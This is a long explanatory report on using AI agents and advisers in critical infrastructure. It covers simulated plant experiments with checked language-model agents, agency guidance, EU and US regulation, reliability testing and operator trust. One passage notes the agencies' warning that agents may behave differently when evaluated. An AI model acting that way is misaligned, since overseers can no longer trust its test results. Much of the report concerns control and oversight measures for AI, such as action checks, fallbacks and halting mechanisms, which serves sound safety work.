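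The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump, a leak or a loss of cooling. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They then tried language-model agents with five arrangements for checking:

- *No check*, apart from making sure that each command was valid.
- *Model review*, in which the same language model judged the proposal in a second call.
- *Simulation*, in which a copy of the plant ran 30 minutes ahead and the software looked for a plan that fixed the problem or at least improved on doing nothing.
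- *Fixed rules*, which required the agent to cite measurements, name the hazard and follow written procedures. The language model's own diagnosis did not count as evidence.
- *Rules and simulation*, which added a 30-minute projection to the rules.

The last arrangement rejected any action projected to cross a protective limit or to use up too much of the safety margin. For an upper limit, the researchers define the margin as

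m = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value),

so it is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. Take the reactor's pressure, which is normally 3.0 bar and triggers an interlock at 4.0 bar. If the pressure would peak at 3.4 bar without any action, the smallest margin is 0.6. If it would peak at 3.7 bar with the proposed action, the smallest margin is 0.3. The check rejects the action because the margin falls by more than 0.2, even though the pressure never reaches the limit. (The actual check uses the smallest margin across all the monitored readings.)

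The number of plant stops in 20 scenarios was:

| Model | No check | Model review | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the agent could act again every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it made a new decision only after certain events, such as a new high-priority alarm.

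In the event-driven runs, checked agents using GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B reduced the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. But the same three models had only 7 stops without a check, so most of the benefit came from having an agent rather than from the check. Many of the recoverable faults had a simple remedy, such as starting a spare pump.

Checks made more difference when the agent acted repeatedly, perhaps because it had more chances to do harm. They also helped Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the three open models. It took no action without a check in the four scenarios with a single failed pump, but started a spare pump within two and a half minutes when the fixed rules were in place. The checks may have helped this model by guiding it to an answer, through the required form and the feedback after a rejection, rather than by blocking bad actions.

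With review by a language model, stops rose in two of the five rows, from 9 to 11 and from 13 to 15, and fell in one, from 7 to 6. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences this small may be due to chance. The reviewer let through some actions that led to stops and blocked others that might have helped. It judged a written description without calculating what would happen, and because it was the same model as the agent, it may have made the same mistakes.

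A single bad action could do a lot of damage. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking, and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level. The control system then drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. The simulation check instead selected a lower feed rate and a higher temperature target at the top of the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

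In four scenarios, no single action that the researchers evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. All four involved a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns the column's vapour back into liquid. Starting a pump, reducing the feed or requesting emergency cooling was not enough. A sequence of actions or extra equipment might have worked, but an agent limited to these single actions should call for help or a controlled shutdown. It would earn no points for doing so on a benchmark that counts only avoided stops.

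In two ways, the simulation made the checks look better than they would in a real plant. The copy of the plant was perfect, while a real plant always differs somewhat from its model. The researchers also paused the plant's clock while the agent and the check worked. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took an average of 405 seconds (nearly seven minutes) per decision. In the fastest scenario, the plant stopped about seven minutes after the fault, so without the pause such a decision could have come too late.

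The interlocks also had an unrealistic advantage because they used the plant's true state, so a biased sensor could not affect them. Real interlocks need their own sensors, which can fail. Even with correct information, an interlock can't make broken equipment work. For example, it could order a vent fully open when a fault limited the valve to 20%.

### The guidance of December 2025

In guidance announced on 3 December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and partners including the NSA recommend many of these barriers (NSA, 2025). They want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. They also say that staff should know how to bypass or replace the AI, and that the utility should add the AI's possible failures to its existing safety and emergency procedures.

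The agencies advise setting thresholds for performance and safety in advance. If the AI's results fall below a threshold, the plant goes back to systems without AI. Because the threshold is already set, operators do not have to argue during a fault about whether the AI is still good enough.

The guidance favours a one-way flow of data. The plant pushes selected readings out to the AI, which gets no permanent connection back into OT. An attacker who takes over the AI then can't use it as a route to the equipment. It also means a person has to enter any change the AI recommends. A company that wants AI to act by itself must either run it inside OT or open a path inwards, as Google did when it sent commands from the cloud.

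The agencies advise utilities to limit such active control when no human is in the loop. They also suggest adding points at which a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor. They want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its commands from an operator's. Contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch off AI features built into equipment.

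The guidance is voluntary and based on engineering experience rather than on trials of the measures it recommends. Several companies, including BP and Cisco, contributed to it. Its main ideas are consistent with the evidence from OperAItor and the design of Google's system, but neither tested all of those ideas together.

### Should language models make safety decisions?

Language models have become much more capable since December 2025, so the agencies' advice against using them for safety decisions in OT may be out of date.

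In their May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), CISA and their partners still recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, which makes good test results less reassuring. In July, writing about cyber defence, ASD (2026) still asked for explicit limits on what agents do by themselves and a way to halt them.

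An AI that is usually right can still be wrong too often for critical infrastructure. Bye notes that developers speak of 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Suppose an AI is wrong 6% of the time and every wrong answer is unsafe. To reach one in a million, the checks on its answers could together miss only 1 error in 60,000. Three checks that each miss 1 error in 100 would be more than enough if they were independent, but Bye warns that there may be common causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

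A much better model might reach that failure rate by itself, but proving it would take about three million test cases without a failure, by the same statistics that required 3,000 cases for a rate of one in a thousand. Writing those cases would be harder than paying to run them, because they would have to resemble what a real plant will face, including faults that nobody has seen. Vyas and Mercangöz paid $1.58 in model fees for 100 runs with GPT-5 nano, and at that price three million runs would cost about $47,000. A utility would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

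The advice against using language models still holds for protective functions such as relays and interlocks. Conventional devices already do this work quickly, and engineers can test them thoroughly, so a language model would add risk for little benefit.

The possibility of error is a weaker reason to keep language models away from other operating decisions than to keep them away from the interlocks. The agents in OperAItor never had authority over the interlocks, and they still prevented more than half of the plant stops in most of the tests. Bye describes the same division for nuclear plants, where the claim that a plant is safe can rest on traditional systems while AI works alongside them. A utility could let a model propose when to start a spare pump or reduce the feed, as long as the plant would stay safe even if every proposal were wrong.

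## What do laws and regulators require?

The European Union has a general law on AI, but its main duties for infrastructure apply only to AI that protects people or property from harm. The United States has no equivalent law, and its grid companies, nuclear plants and air traffic controllers follow the rules of their own sectors, which mostly concern people and results rather than software.

### What counts as a safety component in the EU

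The AI Act, which the European Union (2024) published as Regulation 2024/1689, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in managing digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex III omits railways and aviation because the EU regulates them through separate safety laws. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly, though the European Commission must consider the high-risk requirements when it writes new aviation rules.

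In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that runs water pumps when electricity is cheap normally wouldn't qualify, but it would if a wrong command could burst a main and flood a street.

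The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 take a narrower view. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, a safety component under the draft must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a dangerous situation or supervising another safety system. The organisation using it must also be one that its government has designated as a critical entity. The same program could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

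The examples for electricity grids in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile:

| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
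| Warns of a likely outage, so that an operator can switch loads | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, under human supervision | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The first two rows could describe the same software. The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. It points out that a false warning doesn't cause an outage, but it doesn't consider what happens when the software fails to warn of a real problem. Operators who rely on the warnings may have stopped looking for trouble themselves.

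### Duties for the designer and the user

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A grid company that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It lists five things that the overseers must be able to do. For a tool that proposes switching changes, they might look like this:

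| What the design must allow | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system's abilities and limits, and noticing malfunctions | The operator knows that the fast calculation ignores voltage |
| Staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | The screen doesn't present a proposal as settled |
| Interpreting the output correctly | The operator can see which line and which failure a plan is for |
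| Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output | The operator can choose another plan or undo the switching |
| Interrupting the system so that it stops in a safe state | The operator can turn the tool off and carry on with conventional software |

The last requirement is easy to meet for an AI system that only gives advice, but harder for one that controls the grid, because stopping it after the second of three switching steps could leave the grid in a worse state than either the old arrangement or the new one.

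Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. They do less to protect an operator's attention, since the Act does not limit how many recommendations one person may have to review in an hour.

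Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. For infrastructure, the Act defines such an incident as a "serious and irreversible disruption". A blackout may not qualify if power returns the same evening, although any resulting death or serious injury would count separately.

Under a lighter duty that applies to all kinds of AI, companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI. But since the 2026 amendments, the Act states that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

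### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU's safety laws cover.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act does not apply to a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so the deadline for a state-owned grid company may depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

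The exemption covers a product model rather than a single installation. If a supplier sells one copy of a switching adviser in November 2027, it can sell fifty more in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, all the requirements apply, including a formal assessment. This gives suppliers a reason to leave old software alone even when an update would make it safer. The amendments refer to changes in "design", and it is unclear whether retraining an AI model on new data counts as a design change.

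### Two test cases

GridOptions, the tool that advises TenneT on substation switching, may not count as AI under the Act. The Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people, and none of the tool's four steps uses a trained model. But the tool searches for plans by itself, so lawyers could argue either way. A version built on a learned controller would clearly count as AI.

Whether that version is high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component. It would protect equipment and customers by helping to keep lines within their limits after a failure, and the Commission's example of support for decisions on load distribution suggests that it is a safety component. The example of outage warnings suggests that it is not, since there too an operator receives information, has other tools and decides what to switch. A day-ahead adviser is probably not high-risk if operators check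 its plans in a separate simulator. That could change if the company dropped the check or came to depend on the tool in emergencies, because a wrong plan could then overload a line before anyone noticed.

The other case is an automatic buyer of balancing energy like Swissgrid's Optimizer. Switzerland is outside the EU, so this case assumes that a grid company in the EU uses the same tool. The Commission does not class imbalance forecasts as high-risk, even though it accepts that a faulty one can affect grid stability. The Optimizer goes further because it also activates the offers. Its stated purpose is economic, so whether it is high-risk depends mainly on what would happen if it failed. If it bought 100 MW too much, other automatic controls would probably correct the error. But if nothing limited its orders, it could buy 2,000 MW in the wrong direction and endanger the supply. A cap on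 its orders, enforced outside the AI, would limit the harm and might also settle whether the tool is high-risk.

Both tools therefore probably avoid the high-risk duties, but an anomaly detector that never acts on the grid may be subject to them. The Act classifies AI by its safety role and by the harm its failure could do, rather than by how much it does without approval. A good argument for this approach is that independent safeguards make a failure less dangerous. But as a result, Article 14's oversight rules may not apply to a tool that acts by itself all day.

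### American rules by sector

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. These standards require grid companies to have certified operators at their real-time desks and to stay within the same limits whatever software they use. A company that overloads a line breaks the same standard whether its AI or an operator working alone made the mistake.

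NERC's cyber-security standards come closer to regulating the software itself. They cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. That would probably include software that buys balancing energy automatically, but not software that only gives day-ahead advice and has no connection to the controls. The American rules thus distinguish between the two test cases, which the EU's high-risk category may not do.

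Nuclear regulation relies more on human operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long allowed only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls, a rule that can accommodate AI that gives advice but is an obstacle to AI that operates the controls itself. The commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI set out four levels of autonomy, from software that offers insight to a machine that decides without human intervention, to help its staff prepare to review each kind.

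The Federal Aviation Administration both regulates aviation safety and runs air traffic control. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes between a model that stays fixed after training and one that keeps learning in use. The difference matters for any approval because test results apply only to the version tested.

Other federal advice, including the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC on AI in operational technology, is voluntary.

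### New York asks for a list

State regulators often don't know where their utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with their policies and procedures for managing those uses. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks for managing AI. The commission's concerns include false output from AI, cyber-attacks and "functional brittleness".

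The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people set. A New York utility that used GridOptions would therefore have to include it on its list, whatever the system's status in Europe.

Utilities must also state which type of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, and report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The article calls the requirement one of the first of its kind in the country.

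The first filings were due by 16 November. National Grid said in response to the order that it would provide the inventory, and pointed to its existing policies on customer data. Con Edison listed customer service, inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment problems among its uses of AI. None of these amounts to control of the grid, although a missed equipment fault can be dangerous.

An inventory is a modest requirement, but regulators need one before they can do much else. If the reports showed that six utilities relied on the same model for outage predictions, the commission could ask what each would do without it. The commission would also have to ask how often the predictions are wrong and whether operators notice, since a list of uses doesn't include that information.

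### Depending on a few suppliers

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, that AI is entering American infrastructure faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison makes a similar outcome plausible, but it can't show how likely that outcome is.

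They also worry that investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. They had earlier warned about the same concentration in cloud computing, and several large outages have since shown the danger. AI and infrastructure also depend on each other. Data centres need power, water and telecommunications, so a blackout could disable an AI service that operators need to restore power.

When many utilities rely on the same supplier, their AI tools can fail together, even if no single tool is less reliable. Suppose 50 utilities each have an AI tool that is out of service one day in 1,000. If the tools fail independently, three or more will be down on the same day about once in 145 years. If all 50 use the same supplier and fail together, they will all lose their tools about once in 2.7 years. Each utility loses its tool equally often in both cases, but with a shared supplier, the neighbours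 that might have helped have lost theirs too. A faulty update could be worse than an outage, because it might give 50 control rooms the same bad advice while appearing to work normally.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They recommend that federal and state governments, as well as companies, now apply established practices for making technology resilient, because they think later corrections would be difficult and prohibitively expensive. In a control room, the ability to reverse course would include conventional software that still works, staff who have used it recently, and a contract that lets the utility change suppliers.

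Some contracts may make this harder. According to Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, the Commission's draft guidelines treat multi-purpose products such as agent platforms as high-risk unless their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. This gives suppliers a reason to exclude those uses. If a utility still builds a safety tool on such a product, it takes on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to share documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, but the 2026 amendments exempt it if it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The Act separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it. The utility could therefore still negotiate for help, though a small water company has little bargaining power.

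Another proposal would regulate or support the suppliers directly. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) maps how AI depends on other infrastructure sectors and argues that existing rules do not adequately manage risks across the AI sector. It recommends that the US government designate AI as critical infrastructure in its own right, with CISA leading on cyber-security. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that this would make federal resources available, but that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. Designation might make the suppliers more secure, but it would not by itself give a utility a second supplier.

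### The case against heavier rules

The EU's experience supports some of the objections to regulation. It postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A company that tried to comply in 2026 might have paid for an assessment before the details of the requirements were settled. But the postponement also adds 16 months without those duties, during which companies can install systems that may remain exempt for years.

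Rules can also delay useful tools. Suppose a rule made Britain's NESO wait an extra year for its switching tool and the estimated £75 million saving, and a major blackout would cost £5 billion. Considering only these costs, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a blackout that year by at least

£75 million / £5 billion = 1.5 percentage points.

An advisory tool seems unlikely to add that much risk if operators simulate every plan before using it, though a controller that could disconnect a city by itself might. The calculation also leaves out any blackouts that the tool would prevent, and counting them would strengthen the case against delay. On the other hand, NESO's ten-year timetable has little to do with AI law, and NESO could do much of the compliance work in the meantime.

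Attackers can use AI without waiting for regulators. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the OT Cyber Coalition published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, warns that attackers are using AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The coalition wants the US government to make it easier to use AI for defence in operational technology. It is an industry group, and some of its members sell security products, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The argument applies less to the AI Act, because the Commission's draft excludes AI used solely for cyber-security from the infrastructure category.

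The cost objection is strongest against broad rules that regulate a meter-reading program as strictly as a reactor's controls. The AI Act's narrow definition mostly avoids this problem. A careful utility would meet many of the Act's requirements anyway, such as keeping logs and training the people who supervise the system.

### Who pays when an approved action causes harm?

The EU AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation, so residents could not claim compensation under it if an AI recommended a switching plan, an operator approved it, and the plan blacked out their town. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

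A revised EU directive on product liability fills part of the gap. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective program can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. It does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a factory with ruined machinery or a grid company with a burnt-out transformer would have to rely on a contract or national law. The supplier could then point to the operator's approval in the log and argue that the utility made the decision.

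In the United States, utilities' terms of service often limit claims over outages to cases of gross negligence. New York's highest court upheld a gross negligence claim against Con Edison in 1981 over the 1977 blackout. A court that applied this standard to AI would have to decide whether it was grossly negligent to approve a recommendation without checking it, and might also have to decide whether it was grossly negligent to ignore one that turned out to be right.

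### Testing after updates

Providers of high-risk infrastructure AI in the EU assess their own systems. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which the provider also carries out, but the provider can avoid this by describing planned changes in advance. National authorities supervise these systems even when one company developed both the model and the product built on it, so the strictness of the checks may vary by country.

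NERC's standards require companies to verify that a change to an important control system has not weakened its security. A new version of a model could pass that check and still give worse advice about congestion. When a supplier updates a language model every few months, the utility may be the only party with both a reason to test each version on its own grid and the data to do so. It can run that test only if the supplier announces the change and keeps the old version available during the test.

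### Rules that require oversight without measuring it

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A provider could satisfy much of it with a clear screen, a good manual and a stop button, without finding out whether operators stop bad recommendations in time. The American standards require operators to be certified, but not to be tested on how well they supervise a particular AI.

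A regulator could require utilities to report how many deliberately wrong recommendations their operators reject in a simulator. If operators rejected 45 out of 50, their estimated rejection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. A test of this size couldn't reliably distinguish good oversight from excellent oversight, but it could identify a control room where operators approve nearly everything.

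## How long does it take to build an effective human-AI team?

A utility can introduce a narrow AI tool within months, but it may need years to show that an AI can safely make serious decisions by itself. The work falls into five periods, some of which can overlap:

| Period | How long it takes | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that the AI is safe enough | 3.4 years at one desk to rule out more than one serious failure per 10,000 hours | Training, and drafting new procedures |
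| Training operators | About three years for a new British air traffic controller, and six to 14 months for a new grid operator | Tests in simulation and shadow trials |
| Learning when to rely on the AI | Unknown for professional operators | Shadow trials, if operators find out how the AI did |
| Changing procedures | From a few months to several years | Drafting can start early, but approval has to wait for test results |
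| Relearning after an update | Unknown | Simulator practice before the new version goes live |

### Proving the system

Suppose a utility wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an AI causes fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 hours. If the AI fails at a steady rate of *p* per hour, its chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is about

e^(−pn),

which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. This gives statisticians their "rule of three": after *n* hours without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. The utility therefore needs

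3 / (1/10,000) = 30,000 hours,

or about 3.4 years at one desk that runs day and night.

One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,400 hours, or 5.4 years. The AI also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An AI that fails once in 20,000 hours is twice as good as it needs to be, but would finish the test without a failure only 22% of the time. For an AI that fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance would be 74%.

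The target is lenient, since it allows a serious failure at each desk about every 14 months. If the target were one failure in a million hours, the test would take 342 years. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, reports that civil aviation researchers faced this problem in the 1990s and concluded that confidence in very high levels of safety has to come partly from evidence other than safe operation, such as analysis of the design.

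### What can shorten the test?

Ten desks running the same AI would collect 30,000 hours of operation in about four months. But if they ran from May to August, those hours would include no winter evening peaks. If all ten also covered the same region, they would go through the same storms, so an hour of operation at all ten may be worth little more than an hour at one.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied test runs that are not independent, with examples from nuclear plants and self-driving cars. In some cases, a perfect record justified less confidence than a record with a few failures, because the perfect record may be a sign that the tests keep repeating one easy case. A utility should therefore spread its desks across regions and test them in every season, which will probably take at least a year however many desks there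 are.

Simulation can save much more time. Ten computers that each run a simulated grid at 100 times normal speed would cover 30,000 hours in 30 hours, and engineers can add as many storms and equipment failures as they like. But this shows only how the AI performs on the simulated grid. If the simulator does not include power plants disconnecting at high voltage, even a million simulated hours will not reveal that the AI handles these disconnections badly. Engineers therefore spend much of the time saved checking the simulator against the real grid.

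A shadow trial uses real conditions and puts nobody at risk, but it can only collect live data in real time. Researchers also need a simulator to estimate what the AI's decisions would have led to, as in Project Bluebird's planned trial.

Poor records can undo the benefit of a long trial. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses the example of a monitor that can make a car brake. A log may show that the monitor made four errors but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use it cautiously. A control-room log that records only "operator rejected the plan" has the same weakness, because it doesn't show whether the plan would have overloaded a line or merely cost too much.

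Independent safeguards can shorten the test further. If an action check stops 99 of every 100 unsafe proposals, the AI needs to make fewer than one unsafe proposal in 100 hours to meet the target of one in 10,000. The utility can show this with 300 hours of operation without an unsafe proposal, which takes less than two weeks. It can test the check separately with 300 deliberately unsafe proposals. If the check stops them all, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. Each result has 95% confidence, so the utility can be about 90% confident in both.

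This shortcut works only if the AI's errors are independent of the check's and the 300 hours include the conditions in which the AI is most likely to be wrong.

### Starting before the proof is complete

Regulators let a new type of aircraft carry passengers before they have decades of evidence that it is safe. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares roughly 1,000 test flights before certification with the 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 family had since made. No test programme could have covered so many flights. The paper argues that regulators initially need enough confidence for only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and that safe flights in that period then support a larger fleet in the next.

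A utility could begin by using the AI at one desk, during quiet hours and with a cap on the size of each action, then relax these limits as experience accumulates. The AI would be useful long before the 3.4 years were over. But early users would still bear some of the risk that the initial evidence was wrong, so this approach suits tasks in which an early failure would be easy to correct. That may include balancing energy, but not restoring a city's power after a blackout.

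### Training the operators

Training to be an air traffic controller in Britain takes around three years, according to City, University of London's *How to become an air traffic controller*. NATS's *Becoming an air traffic controller* (2014) gives three to four years, counted from the first application. Most trainees spend 12 to 18 months at a training college, according to NATS's *Training to be an Air Traffic Controller*, then move to an airport or control centre and train with real traffic until they earn a full licence.

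Recruitment adds to the training time. Applicants who reached NATS's assessment centres in autumn 2026 can expect to start in late 2027 at the earliest, and would therefore qualify in about 2030. An airline that wants more controllers for a busy summer depends on hiring done about four years earlier.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, trains entry-level engineers for 12 to 14 months in its *System Operator Development Program*. Trainees first study for a national certification exam, then practise on a simulator, learn how to restart a grid after a blackout, and shadow working operators before qualifying for a particular desk. In a 2025 job advertisement, *Specialist System Operations at System Control (80-100%)*, Swissgrid promises certification after about six months of courses, shadowing and simulator exercises. Applicants need a degree in electrical engineering or a related field, or technical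 training with several years' experience, so the six months cover only the last part of an operator's education.

Those who already hold a licence or certificate need only the part that concerns the AI. Roggatz, Kreienkamp and Koppelkamm (2026), who work for a German company that trains grid operators, give an idea of what that part should contain. They note that many control-room tools are already "black boxes" whose inner workings operators may not know. Operators still have to detect when such a tool malfunctions and take over by hand. For an AI adviser, a course would have to cover:

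- what the AI leaves out, such as voltage or work by field crews;
- which independent readings can reveal a mistake;
- how to take over halfway through a series of switching steps;
- practice with wrong recommendations mixed in among right ones.

None of the training programmes above gives how many hours this would add. ERCOT's outline includes the company's own software but does not mention AI. Learning the controls is probably quick, since TenneT's operators managed their set tasks with GridOptions in one session. Releasing people from shift work may take longer than the lessons. If a control room has 30 operators and can spare two at a time for a three-day course, training everyone takes 45 course days, or nine working weeks.

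Most grid companies already have a simulator on which they could run such a course. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 16 transmission system operators and found that 15 trained their staff on simulators and the other was installing one. A company could use the same simulator to train operators and test the AI, provided it hides some test cases from the AI's developers.

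Simulation may also shorten basic training. In autumn 2025, NATS assessed applicants using technology from Project Bluebird's simulated airspace. NATS (2026) mentions shorter training among the benefits of such technology but gives no figure. It expects to know more about the assessments once the first group has finished college and started work.

### Learning when to rely on the AI

After training, an operator still has to learn when the AI they work with tends to be wrong. How long this takes depends less on hours worked than on how often difficult conditions occur and whether anyone later finds out if the operator or the AI was right.

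Suppose a tool makes 50 recommendations a day and is wrong in 1% of cases on ordinary days and 10% on stormy ones. If there are ten stormy days a year and five operators share the desk equally, each operator would see about 35 errors a year on ordinary days and 10 in storms. An operator who remembers the errors but not the number of recommendations could conclude that storms are not a particular problem, although the tool's error rate is ten times higher in them. The utility can help operators learn the difference sooner by pooling everyone's cases and replaying a year's storms in the simulator over a few days.

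Operators could also start learning during a shadow trial. But if they see the AI's proposals while they work, the proposals may influence their decisions, and the trial would no longer compare the AI with people working alone. Showing operators the proposals after the shift, with a simulation of what would have happened if the proposals had been followed, avoids this problem.

Feedback does not always change people's opinion of an AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people made 30 decisions each about grammar, travel and pictures. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change.

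This looks like stubbornness, but small changes are often reasonable. The researchers compared the estimates with a formula for how beliefs should respond to evidence:

new estimate = (S × old estimate + number right) / (S + number of new cases),

where *S* is the number of earlier cases that the old estimate is worth. Take someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and then sees it make one error. If the estimate is worth ten cases, it should fall to 8/11, or 73%. If it is worth 100 cases, it should fall only to 80/101, or 79%, which many people would still report as 80%.

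Participants were more likely to change their estimate when the result surprised them. When they changed it, they moved it by about 0.95 points for every point the formula recommended, compared with 0.49 points across all cases. Biswas and colleagues warn that the higher figure does not prove near-perfect learning, since it leaves out everyone whose estimate stayed the same. An unchanged estimate also doesn't prove that someone failed to learn. To find out whether operators have learned, a utility would do better to test whether they reject wrong recommendations than to ask how much they trust the tool.

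### When trust rises but performance does not

In a virtual-reality experiment, people came to think better of a teammate presented as an AI, while their teams kept performing worse than teams without one. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings over three sessions. Each member controlled one part of the movement and saw only part of the view. Ten teams were all human. In 12 others, two people worked with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI but who was actually a member of the research team and an expert at the task.

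Participants rated Alice's leadership, helpfulness and trustworthiness more highly over time. Yet teams with Alice passed through fewer rings than the all-human teams, whose third member was new to the task. The gap was statistically significant in the second and third sessions but not in the first. People working with Alice used their controls more and talked less, perhaps to make up for weaknesses they expected in an AI.

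The belief that Alice was an AI may not explain the whole gap. Qin and colleagues tested the two kinds of team in separate phases, and the expert who played Alice had trained to behave consistently, which may have made Alice less flexible than an ordinary person. The experiment still shows that a utility can't use rising trust as evidence that a team is improving.

The longest of these studies lasted five weeks. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, published in October 2026, followed 48 students in 17 teams that solved problems with a language-model teammate called Alex Ivy. In nine teams, Alex challenged the group when it agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged their contributions. The students' responses developed at three speeds:

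- *Immediately*: students seemed to adapt their language to Alex's role from the first session, although this result was statistically weak.
- *From week to week*: their ratings of Alex's helpfulness followed what it had just done. How much they trusted AI before the study made no clear difference.
- *Over the whole study*: teams with the supportive version at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but by the end they rated it higher.

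Students never found the supportive version more helpful than the challenging one, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". The teams that found Alex least helpful reported the greatest improvement in collaboration. They may have grown closer by coping with an irritating teammate, in which case the AI's skill had little to do with the improvement.

The researchers did not measure whether the teams solved problems better. They also changed Alex's settings after the first week and excluded the third session because of a technical fault. Each session had only about ten minutes of chat, so over five weeks a team spent less than an hour with Alex, which is as long as an operator could spend with an AI in a single shift.

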